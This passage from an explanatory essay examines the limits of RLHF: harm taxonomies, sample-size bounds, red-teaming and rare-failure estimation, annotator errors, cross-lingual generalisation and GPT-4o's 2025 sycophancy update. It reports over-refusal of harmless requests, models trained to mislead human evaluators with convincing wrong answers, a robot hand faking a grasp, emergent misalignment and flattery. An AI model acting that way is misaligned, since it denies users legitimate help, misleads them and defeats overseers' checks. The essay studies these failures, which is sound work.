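Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) gave the fullest early statement of these points, spread through a long survey of RLHF's flaws, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call a problem tractable if better methods could solve it within RLHF, and fundamental if solving it would take something other than RLHF. They class limited budgets as fundamental, because a developer that pays annotators to read long conversations can afford fewer judgements. They also class people's inability to judge difficult work well as fundamental, but they consider annotators' often partial view of a situation tractable.

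No affordable set of human judgements will therefore include an example of every *kind* of harmful or poor output. No dataset could contain every bad sequence of words either, but it wouldn't need to if a few thousand examples could represent them all.

### Few categories, many examples

The previous section counted 10^40 possible answers of ten words alone. The number of possible outputs is a problem only if bad outputs come in many kinds, or if some kinds are rare. A thousand random responses will give a fair idea of how often a model is rude, just as a pollster can estimate the opinions of 200 million voters from a random sample of a thousand.

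Harm taxonomies suggest that there are few kinds of harm. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), which describes the BELLS benchmark, sorts harms into 11 categories and states that they cover "every harm type discussed in the literature". *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses 12. If a dozen categories are enough, a developer could cover all harms by buying a few thousand comparisons for each.

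Other lists are longer. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reproduces the categories of two guard models, which screen content for harm. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes another guard model, and *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one from the games platform Roblox. An AI agent generated the categories for *SafetyFlow* (2025).

| Taxonomy | Categories | Distinctive feature |
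|---|---|---|
| LLaVA Guard | 9 | A default set |
| BELLS | 11 | Includes government decision-making |
| *AILuminate* | 12 | 1,000 prompts per category in each of two datasets |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 13 | Based on the MLCommons hazards |
| *AprielGuard* | 16 | Has a separate taxonomy for adversarial attacks |
| Roblox | 25 | Includes deceptive monetisation and misuse of the platform |
| *SafetyFlow* | 51, divided into 265 | Some categories overlap |

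The lists also keep changing. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) compares its taxonomy with 17 others, explains that gaps in existing taxonomies made a new one necessary, and warns that the new one will also need frequent updates. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) groups the 12 *AILuminate* hazards into seven, two of which had to go beyond the standard. The researchers widened one of these, "specialised advice", to include harmful advice that the original category left out.

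Even a complete set of categories would not list the individual failures within them. The earlier advice to pack insulin in checked luggage fits easily under "specialised advice", but that category gives an annotator no reason to ask about baggage holds. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) observes that safety benchmarks are "top-down" because their builders fix the categories, then find or write prompts to match. *AprielGuard*'s developers also considered which benchmark datasets already existed when they chose their taxonomy. That is a sensible way to make testing possible, but it favours harms that someone has already collected.

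The taxonomies do solve the problem of size, at least for common failures, since a few thousand prompts under each heading will probably turn up most of them. The rest of the argument therefore depends on failures that are rare or hard to recognise.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer checks n independent responses and finds no failures. If each response fails with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

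| Clean samples | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at a billion responses | Cost at $1.30 per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million | $1,300 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 | $130,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 | $13 million |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 | $1.3 billion |

Even if 100,000 samples contain no failures, the model could still be failing up to 30,000 times a day. That figure is an upper bound and the true number might be zero, but a test of that size isn't enough to distinguish the two.

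Real tests usually prove less than this because their samples are not independent. Benchmark builders tend to write many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one version will often handle the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction for this. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the effective sample size is only about 29% of the actual number of prompts. By that rough adjustment, 100,000 clean samples count as 29,000, and the bound rises to about 100,000 failures a day.

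Finer categories identify more specific harms, but they leave fewer prompts for each category when the total stays the same. By the rule of three, a clean result on 1,000 prompts in an *AILuminate* category rules out failure rates above 0.3%. *SafetyFlow* has 23,446 prompts across 265 subcategories, or about 88 each, and a clean result on 88 prompts rules out only rates above 3.4%.

To train on a failure, a developer needs examples of it. Finding 100 examples of just one kind of one-in-a-million failure by random sampling takes about 100 million responses. Labeling them at $1.30 each, the crowdworker price discussed earlier, would cost $130 million. At two minutes per label, it would also take about 1,700 people a full year.

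Preference comparisons are poorly suited to this search anyway, since a vote between two harmful responses still produces a winner.

### Searching instead of sampling

In practice, people look for rare failures by trying to provoke them, which is called red-teaming, rather than by labeling ordinary responses. If a failure occurs once in a million ordinary responses but once in every hundred red-team attempts, finding 100 examples takes 10,000 labels and costs $13,000 instead of $130 million. Ganguli and colleagues paid people to write the attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another, which makes each attempt even cheaper.

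Kaur's analysis supports this approach, within limits. If a red-team campaign would draw harmful output from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, its failure against a particular model would cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 responses, all harmless, to get equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 responses rather than once in 1,000. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure would cut the odds by only a third. These rates are illustrative. Kaur notes that laboratories almost never report how often their methods succeed against a model known to be unsafe, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence a failed attack provides.

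The main weakness of red teaming is that it covers only the kinds of failure somebody thought to look for. The crowdworkers who reused one template, for example, added more conversations but no new kinds of failure. Automation doesn't remove the problem. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote 100,000 queries at a time, all asking about one of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances that the researchers had named.

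Kaur also measured how closely two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had a similarity score of 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. Kaur notes that this does not make them bad tests of deliberate attacks, which may look nothing like ordinary use. But unless a model's performance on attack prompts is linked to its performance on ordinary queries, a clean result on the benchmarks puts no limit on how often it gives bad advice to ordinary users such as the traveller with insulin.

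Another objection is that rare failures tend to cluster. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found no failures in three samples for 81.7% of its prompt-model combinations, while a small subset accounted for most of the failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses such patterns to learn where a model tends to fail and then concentrates its sampling there. This can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, but the method requires some early failures or near-failures to learn from, and it explores only the kinds of input its designers built in.

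### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Recent methods can estimate rare failure rates with far fewer samples than the rule of three suggests. One reason for the improvement is that the same prompt can produce many good responses and then a bad one. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that judging Llama 3.1 8B on a single response per prompt contradicts the majority verdict over 20 responses for about 7.5% of prompts. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that even ten responses per prompt would almost never reveal an unsafe output with a probability of one in a million.

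In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small models on 313 plainly harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when it gave only its most probable response, but 74% got at least one harmful response when the researchers drew 10,000 responses to each. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge decided what was harmful. With 10,000 responses per request, a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would by itself flag 63% of requests. The Olmo result suggests a lower rate, since even if every flag were false, the rate would be about one in 50,000.

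Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each test query produces a given behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten most dangerous queries. Suppose the worst 1% of queries produce the behaviour at least once in a million responses (10^−6), and the worst 0.1% at least once in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries:

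| Share of queries | Minimum probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 1 in a million |
| Worst 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Worst 0.01% | About 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| Worst 0.001% | About 1 in 60 (forecast) |

A developer could therefore test 1,000 queries, see no failure, and still predict that the worst of 100,000 queries will fail about once in 60 attempts. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

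Other methods sample from a copy of the model altered to fail more often, and then correct for the alteration. If a failure is 1,000 times as likely in the altered copy, each one counts as a thousandth of a failure, so 100 failures in 1,000 samples imply a true rate of one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimated failure rates as low as one in 100,000 with about 1,000 labels. In their main example, a model has to complete a line of code that compares two secret tokens. It fails if it writes a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret, instead of a secure comparison that always takes the same time. Two thousand samples usually contained no failures, and measuring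 the rate directly took hundreds of thousands of samples. In 37 of 41 tests, their estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

These results seriously weaken the claim that rare failures are too expensive to measure, but they help much less with listing those failures. Reichherzer and colleagues had to specify the insecure line of code before they could estimate how often a model writes it, and Jones and colleagues had to name the chemicals. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, so their forecast leaves out any kind of question missing from the test.

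### Who asks, and what happens next

The parent of a diabetic child, a crime novelist, or a person who means to hurt a relative could all ask a chatbot how much insulin is dangerous. A clear answer might save the child's life or help someone kill the relative, but the annotator who compares two answers sees the same words in each case. If annotators always prefer a refusal, the result is over-refusal, where the model refuses to help the parent because the question resembles a harmful one.

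Whether an output is harmful also depends on how it is used. The plain equality test is fine in a homework exercise but is a vulnerability on a server that checks passwords. It is less dangerous if an engineer reviews the code before using it, but we can't assume that one will. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the accepted changes from a coding agent went into the software unmodified. An annotator comparing two versions of one line doesn't know where the code will run or whether anyone will review it, and might reasonably prefer the shorter version.

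Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that researchers trained with human feedback to grasp an object. The evaluators saw only a flat image of the scene, so the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as grasping it. The evaluators labeled carefully, but the images did not show whether the hand had grasped the object.

Missing information can also reverse a preference. In a numerical example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always rates option A at 1. Option B is worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise rates it at 0. B's average rating is 4, but A wins 60% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on those comparisons will score A higher.

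A developer can add the missing context to the prompt, for example by stating that the user is a nurse or that the code will run on a bank's server. *AILuminate* already writes the prompts in each category for two types of user. Some outputs, such as sexual material about children, are unacceptable in any context.

Adding context makes the list longer, though perhaps not impossibly long. With 12 categories, five types of user, five purposes and five possible outcomes, there are 1,500 combinations. A thousand labels for each would cost about $2 million, which a large developer could afford. A bigger difficulty is that much of this context is unavailable in real use. A user who claims to be a nurse may not be one, and nobody knows the outcome at the time of the response. Labels can teach a model how to act on a stated purpose, but how far it should trust that purpose depends on who actually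 sends such messages, which annotators cannot know.

### Outputs that annotators miss

Annotators sometimes miss a bad response even when they have everything they need to spot it. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked summaries of passages with no time limit and missed more than half of the critical errors. They also warn that training could make this worse. The reward model learns what people approve of, so the policy can gain as much by making a wrong answer convincing as by making it right.

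*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In one, a model was given a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers trained models of 7 billion parameters with RLHF, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each story question, and ten computing students had ten minutes for each program. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

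RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it made people accept more of their wrong answers:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests as the reward | 29.6% | 47.9% |

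Each story question had two possible answers, so evaluators who guessed would accept about half of the wrong ones. They did little better than that before RLHF and worse afterwards, which means the arguments were persuading them to accept wrong answers. The models had learned to invent more plausible quotations and to argue more consistently for one side. Their incorrect programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

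A later check of the code casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. As a result, the policy often couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward model never saw the stories, so it couldn't check whether the policy's answers were correct. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

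Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three settings, the stories with the Chatbot Arena reward model. With the full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The missing text may not have been the only cause of the original pattern, although they claim it was. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

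*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes the original researchers' reply. They argue that truncation is common in practice, and that they deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. This defence limits the story experiments to evidence about training in which neither the policy nor its judge can verify an answer. Such cases exist, especially when annotators can't follow the work, but the experiments don't show that RLHF usually has this effect.

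*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common on a set of marketplace tasks. This is separate evidence that responses can win approval while becoming less honest, though the study measures the model's language and not how many errors people overlooked.

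In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well annotators keep track of their own judgements. Fifty people chose between pairs of responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the page secretly showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and in 91% of those cases they didn't object. Some praised details found only in the rejected response. Their original choices may still have been right, and many of the pairs were probably close, but the result suggests that asking annotators for reasons is a weak way to catch their mistakes.

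The usual accuracy test for reward models is weak in the same way. When Wu reversed 10% of the training labels, the reward model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, a drop that a developer would be unlikely to notice.

More time and better tools do help. Liu and colleagues' annotators, for example, improved a reward model far more when they could search the web and check code. These tools work best when someone can look up the answer or run the program, and are less useful for judging a long piece of research or a plan whose effects will appear months later. Casper and colleagues have such cases in mind when they call the problem fundamental.

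### From listing to training

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that some kinds of bad output will be missing from the data. They don't show that the trained model will produce those outputs, because training also changes a model's behaviour on examples it doesn't include. As with the goldfish poems, a vote on one answer shifts the scores of answers that nobody has read. A model that has learned to refuse a thousand requests for help with fraud will usually refuse one worded in a new way.

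In *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of safety training at Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that they "can't enumerate and train on every possible scenario" in which the model might misbehave. Yet they found that training on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma greatly reduced misconduct in a very different test, where the model itself had to act. Their first attempt at training on close copies of the test scenarios helped only a little. Developers can therefore reduce some failures without listing them first.

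How well a model behaves on unlisted cases depends on how well it generalises, which has to be measured separately. It may generalise well enough that the true number of failures is far below the 30,000 a day that 100,000 clean samples cannot rule out. It may also fail more often than the samples suggest, if nobody thought to test the prompts that cause trouble.

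## How far training carries beyond its examples

Suppose a developer collects thousands of comparisons, all in English, in which annotators prefer careful advice about insulin. Someone then asks about insulin in Hausa, which tens of millions of people in West Africa speak. How much the missing Hausa comparisons matter depends on what the model learned from the English ones.

Preference training may give a model general tendencies, such as doing what the user asks or taking care over medical advice, that carry over to cases unlike the training examples. This can be called the *disposition hypothesis*. The alternative, the *resemblance hypothesis*, is that training changes how the model responds to prompts similar to the training prompts and leaves its other behaviour roughly unchanged.

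If the disposition hypothesis is right, the English comparisons should improve the Hausa answers nearly as much as the English ones. Buying Hausa comparisons would then add little, and most coverage gaps would be harmless. If the resemblance hypothesis is right, the improvement should shrink as prompts become less like the training data, and the developer would have to fill each gap separately.

A model may answer badly in Hausa because it knows little Hausa, rather than because its preference training failed to carry over. Comparing its answers before and after preference training, in both Hausa and the language of the preference data, is more informative, but many studies test only the finished model.

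### Early evidence for a general disposition

The first evidence came from InstructGPT in 2022. Its training data were almost entirely in English and included very little code. Yet when Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one. GPT-3, the model before this training, responded to the same prompt with three more requests for stories. When asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct.

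These examples are only suggestive, because Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how common it was. They also noticed that InstructGPT often answered in English when the user wrote in another language.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (Ouyang et al., 2022) tested how well reward models predict the preferences of labellers whose data they weren't trained on. It split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested the models on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out, compared with 72.4% for the groups in the training data. The drop is small, but all the labellers worked for the same project, so the result doesn't show that the reward models would predict the choices of people with very different values.

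Other behaviour either failed to carry over to new prompts or carried over to prompts where it was inappropriate. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts covered too few questions with false assumptions. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers suspect that their instructions to labellers, which said to reward humility about uncertain claims, taught the model to hedge even when the answer was obvious.

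The toxicity results are similar. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two were about equally toxic, and when told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Its tendency to follow instructions had carried over even to harmful ones.

A year later, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using about 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model, and then had it summarise news articles. GPT-4 judged the summaries against reference summaries. RLHF did better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains only on demonstrations, on both Reddit posts and news, but both methods' scores fell by a similar amount on news.

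For general instructions, Kirk and colleagues took models that other researchers had already trained and tested them on two unfamiliar sets of prompts. On a mixture of public prompts, performance again fell by about the same amount with both methods. On instructions with several steps that build on one another, it fell much less with RLHF. RLHF gave better responses on all three unfamiliar tests, as the disposition hypothesis predicts, but its performance fell clearly less only on the hardest one, the multi-step instructions.

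It also made the responses less varied. The researchers drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, and its summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. A stronger KL penalty reduced variety further. Annotators who compare such a model's responses in the next round may therefore have even less variety to choose from.

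### From English to other languages

Language is a useful test of the two hypotheses because researchers can keep the task the same while changing how familiar the prompt is.

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) report the best evidence for the disposition hypothesis in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They used DPO to train several models on 24,576 pairs of English texts, with one toxic and one non-toxic text in each pair. They then gave the models about 1,000 toxic openings in each of 17 languages, sampled 25 short continuations of each opening, and counted how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

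| Model | Before training | After English-only training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | 56.8% | 23.2% |

These figures are averages over all 17 languages. For mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers adjusted under 2% of their parameters. The continuations also became somewhat less fluent by an automatic measure.

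The researchers looked inside the models to see why this worked and found that the same internal units responded to toxic prompts in many languages and made toxic words in many languages more likely. DPO on English text made these units less active, so it also affected the other languages in which the model used them.

Refusing harmful requests seems to carry over less well. Li, Yong and Bach contrast their result with earlier studies that found limited transfer of refusals, even to Chinese. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites one estimate that RLHF reduced harmful outputs by about 45% in high-resource languages, which have a lot of text and labelled data, but by only 20% in low-resource ones. At those rates, a model that first gave harmful answers to 40% of test requests in both groups would end at 22% in the high-resource languages and 32% in the others. This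 before-and-after comparison falls between the two hypotheses, because the training carried over but had less than half the effect. However, the estimate dates from earlier models, and *LSR* does not repeat the measurement.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and finds a persistent safety gap between low-resource and high-resource languages. In one of them, Deng and colleagues (2024) found harmful content about three times as likely in low-resource languages. Another study, by Inuwa-Dutse (2025), tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, in Hausa and found that it presented toxic local products as safe for people. This can happen without a malicious user, and it may also happen because the model lacks knowledge about the products, which more preference comparisons in English could not provide.

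Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the shortage of preference data from native speakers and partly to uneven pre-training. Some of the methods they review suggest that models also fail to use what they already know. Liang and colleagues (2026), for example, found a small set of weights that matter for safety in high-resource languages, and edited the model so that harmful requests in other languages engaged them too. This made harmful responses less common in low-resource languages without further training. The model apparently could already decline such requests, but the unfamiliar prompts had not triggered that ability.

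*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) supports this account. It compares how models represent harmful prompts internally and finds that those in low-resource languages are only weakly connected to the patterns that English safety training relies on. Prompts adapted to the local culture closely resembled direct translations into the same language, so the language mattered more than the wording. The evidence is correlational, and the paper does not claim that the weak connection causes unsafe answers.

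When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it found minimal differences in how the model handled harmful requests across seven widely used languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. All seven have large amounts of written text, so the result is weak evidence about languages with less, such as Hausa. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the model generalised from English or Anthropic trained it on all seven.

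Models don't always behave more safely in English than in other languages. Government AI safety institutes jointly tested two models as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Britain's AI Security Institute reports that the models behaved safely in about 40% of the English tests, only marginally more often than in other languages. For some risks, they behaved safely less often in English. The highest rate of safe behavior in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The rate was about 99% in an earlier exercise on conversations, but that exercise used different models and topics.

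### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

Transfer can also fail in the reward model. Kirk and colleagues' reward model correctly predicted 75.8% of people's choices between Reddit summaries and 71.6% of their choices between news summaries. People also agreed with one another less about the news summaries, so the lower accuracy may not mean that the reward model was worse at judging them.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a harder test with less reassuring results, examined whether 24 reward models could adjust to what a particular user wants. Each of its 1,097 items contains four responses in different styles and a set of prompts, each written so that only one response fits. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that has learned one general idea of a good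 answer will tend to give the same response the highest score for both prompts.

The best reward model, one of Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2 models, chose correctly in 69.97% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The best result at picking the right response out of four was 49.27%, where guessing would give 25%. Rewording a prompt also changed the scores. The Skywork model ranked the four responses in the same order across three versions of a prompt with the same meaning only 58% of the time.

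A reward model from the Tülu 3 project also did better than the project's DPO model, getting 62.7% of pairs right compared with 55.4%. The DPO model was scored by the rewards that its own probabilities imply. Since the two share the same underlying model, a separate reward model may be more accurate on unfamiliar preferences, though this is a single comparison.

These scores show that reward models handle varied preferences poorly, but they don't directly measure a loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data, because the benchmark has no matching set of familiar prompts. Language models wrote both the responses and the tailored prompts, so some rankings scored as errors could be reasonable. The benchmark is entirely in English and varies only style. Zhou and Li did not test whether a higher-scoring reward model trains a better policy.

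In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* project, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 preference pairs and used it for RLHF on models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. When they included RLHF prompts unlike those in the reward model's data, training often became unstable or collapsed, which they attributed to inaccurate or misleading rewards. They therefore restricted RLHF to prompts from the reward model's dataset and removed those on mathematics and competitive programming. In an early experiment, including mathematics prompts had lowered scores on a 2025 mathematics competition by 2%.

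Their training method may help explain the instability. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses, and the update for each depends on this quantity:

advantage = (score − average score of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight scores

Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, only the relative differences count. If the eight responses are equally good and the reward model's scores differ by a few hundredths of a point through error alone, the resulting updates are as large as those from real differences in quality. The researchers had also removed the KL penalty, which would have limited how far bad rewards could move the policy. Other RLHF methods might be less affected by unfamiliar prompts.

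The same project also produced some of the best recent evidence for wide transfer. RLHF raised the models' scores on mathematics and programming tests, although it used no prompts from either subject. Wang, Lee and colleagues think this happened mainly because the models became less wordy and repetitive, which left them more room to finish their reasoning within a length limit. If they are right, a habit of writing concisely carried over and happened to help with mathematics. But RLHF lowered scores on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions. The researchers attribute this partly to a conflict between what people tend to prefer and what the instructions strictly require.

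### When the training data fit more than one rule

The two hypotheses can predict the same behaviour on the training prompts. On English data, a model that is careful about all medical questions will get the same reward as one that is careful only about medical questions in English. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse what training does in such a case.

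They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies and let training change only how often the model uses each one. Policy i has weight w_i, which is its share of responses, and average training reward r_i. The weights come from adjustable numbers η_i, with w_i proportional to exp(η_i), and training changes them at this rate:

rate of change of η_i = w_i × (r_i − average reward of the mixture)

Policies that do worse than the best eventually disappear. But among policies that do equally well on the training data, the one that starts with more weight grows faster, because the change in a policy's weight scales with its current weight.

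Suppose the model starts by using the English-only policy 40% of the time, a generally careful policy 20% of the time and a careless policy the other 40%. The first two earn a reward of 1 and the careless policy earns 0. By the time training has cut the careless policy to 1%, the English-only policy has about 88% and the generally careful one about 11%. The English-only policy's lead over the careful one has grown from two-to-one to eight-to-one, although no training example favoured one over the other. In this simplified account, how training generalises depends on tendencies the model already had, and more English data would only widen the lead.

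Barzdukas and colleagues then built a real model with this property. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to respond to multiple-choice questions under one of two names. As Alice, it answered questions labelled "A" and refused those labelled "B". As Bob, it did the reverse. At first it used each name about half the time. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on questions labelled "A", rewarding correct answers.

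Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but it fell from 40% to zero when the same questions were labelled "B". Since the questions were identical, the model could still answer them, but training had made it respond as Alice almost every time. The researchers found the same pattern in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and when they replaced the labels with two different kinds of test question.

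This shows that a model can succeed in training and fail completely elsewhere, but not how often that happens. The researchers deliberately put the two policies into the model, and no ordinary developer would teach a model to refuse half its questions. The reward also came from an answer key instead of human preferences.

Narrow training can change far more than the developer intended. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then behaved badly on prompts unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice or asserting that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. The effect did not appear when the user in the training prompts asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

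The code was insecure in both cases, so the model must have been learning from more than the code. A natural reading is that writing insecure code for an unsuspecting user fits a general tendency to harm people, while writing it for a class fits a tendency to be helpful. Questions about AI and humanity look nothing like requests for code, so the resemblance hypothesis cannot easily explain this result. But the result offers little reassurance to a developer with gaps in its preference data. Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF, but a preference dataset that rewards a narrow kind of bad behaviour could plausibly have similar effects.

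### Which data carry furthest

The best-supported predictor of transfer is how similarly the model represents the training examples and the new cases. Li, Yong and Bach measured how well a model could match a sentence with its translation, and found that this correlated strongly with how much training in English reduced toxicity in the other language. A developer could run this test before buying any comparisons. The evidence covers 17 languages and has a plausible mechanism, but it concerns only one behaviour. Representations also depend largely on pre-training, so preference data alone may not improve them.

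Weaker evidence suggests that data generalise better when they rule out easy but wrong rules. Wang, Lee and colleagues built some of their preference pairs by taking the good response from a weaker language model and the bad one from a stronger model that had answered a slightly different question. A reward model cannot get these pairs right just by favouring the more polished writing. The change of stated purpose in Betley and colleagues' experiment also made a different rule fit the data. Kutasov and colleagues' result with ethical dilemmas is consistent with the same idea. But each of these results comes from a single group, and none isolates the feature of the data that made the difference.

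Adding examples from the missing area helps more reliably, provided the examples are good. Lemofouet and colleagues report that 40,000 carefully filtered Hindi examples worked as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. They also describe a safety filter trained on culturally adapted data in nine languages. It did better outside English than filters trained on translated English data, and it worked in some languages that were not in its training data. Filters only have to recognise harmful text, so the filter's results may not carry over to a model that has to write a good answer.

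The number of comparisons is by itself a poor guide to how far training will carry. Even Li and colleagues' encouraging theorem assumes good coverage. On the Hausa question, the developer would probably learn more from a few hundred comparisons by Hausa speakers than from another 100,000 in English, and could use some of the Hausa comparisons to test whether the English training had carried over at all.

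## Failures seen in released chat models

The same bad behaviour in a released model can come from a coverage gap in the preference data, biased labels, a badly weighted reward or a missing test. Few outsiders can check what the preference data contained, so a coverage gap is easy to blame. Three failures are documented publicly well enough to compare these explanations: a 2025 version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, safety training that weakens in long conversations, and models that refuse harmless requests.

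### GPT-4o's flattering update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model, and finished the next day. The updated model showed sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of these events.

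The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the mixture of rewards OpenAI already used for qualities such as correctness and safety. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

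A small change in the mixture can have a large effect. Suppose a flattering reply scores one point lower than a candid one on the main reward, but two points higher on predicted user votes. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the votes have 20%, the flattering reply ends up 0.4 points behind. At 60% and 40%, it is 0.2 points ahead. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(−4), or 0.02, in the first case and by exp(2), or 7.4, in the second. Shifting a fifth of the weight has made flattery about 400 times as likely relative to candour. (These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published its weights.)

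*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes a suggestion from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response. A user who has just described a quarrel with a friend is not a neutral judge of a reply that takes the friend's side. Bai and colleagues' paid annotators also judged replies to their own messages, but they were less likely to be asking about their own lives.

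### Why the tests missed it

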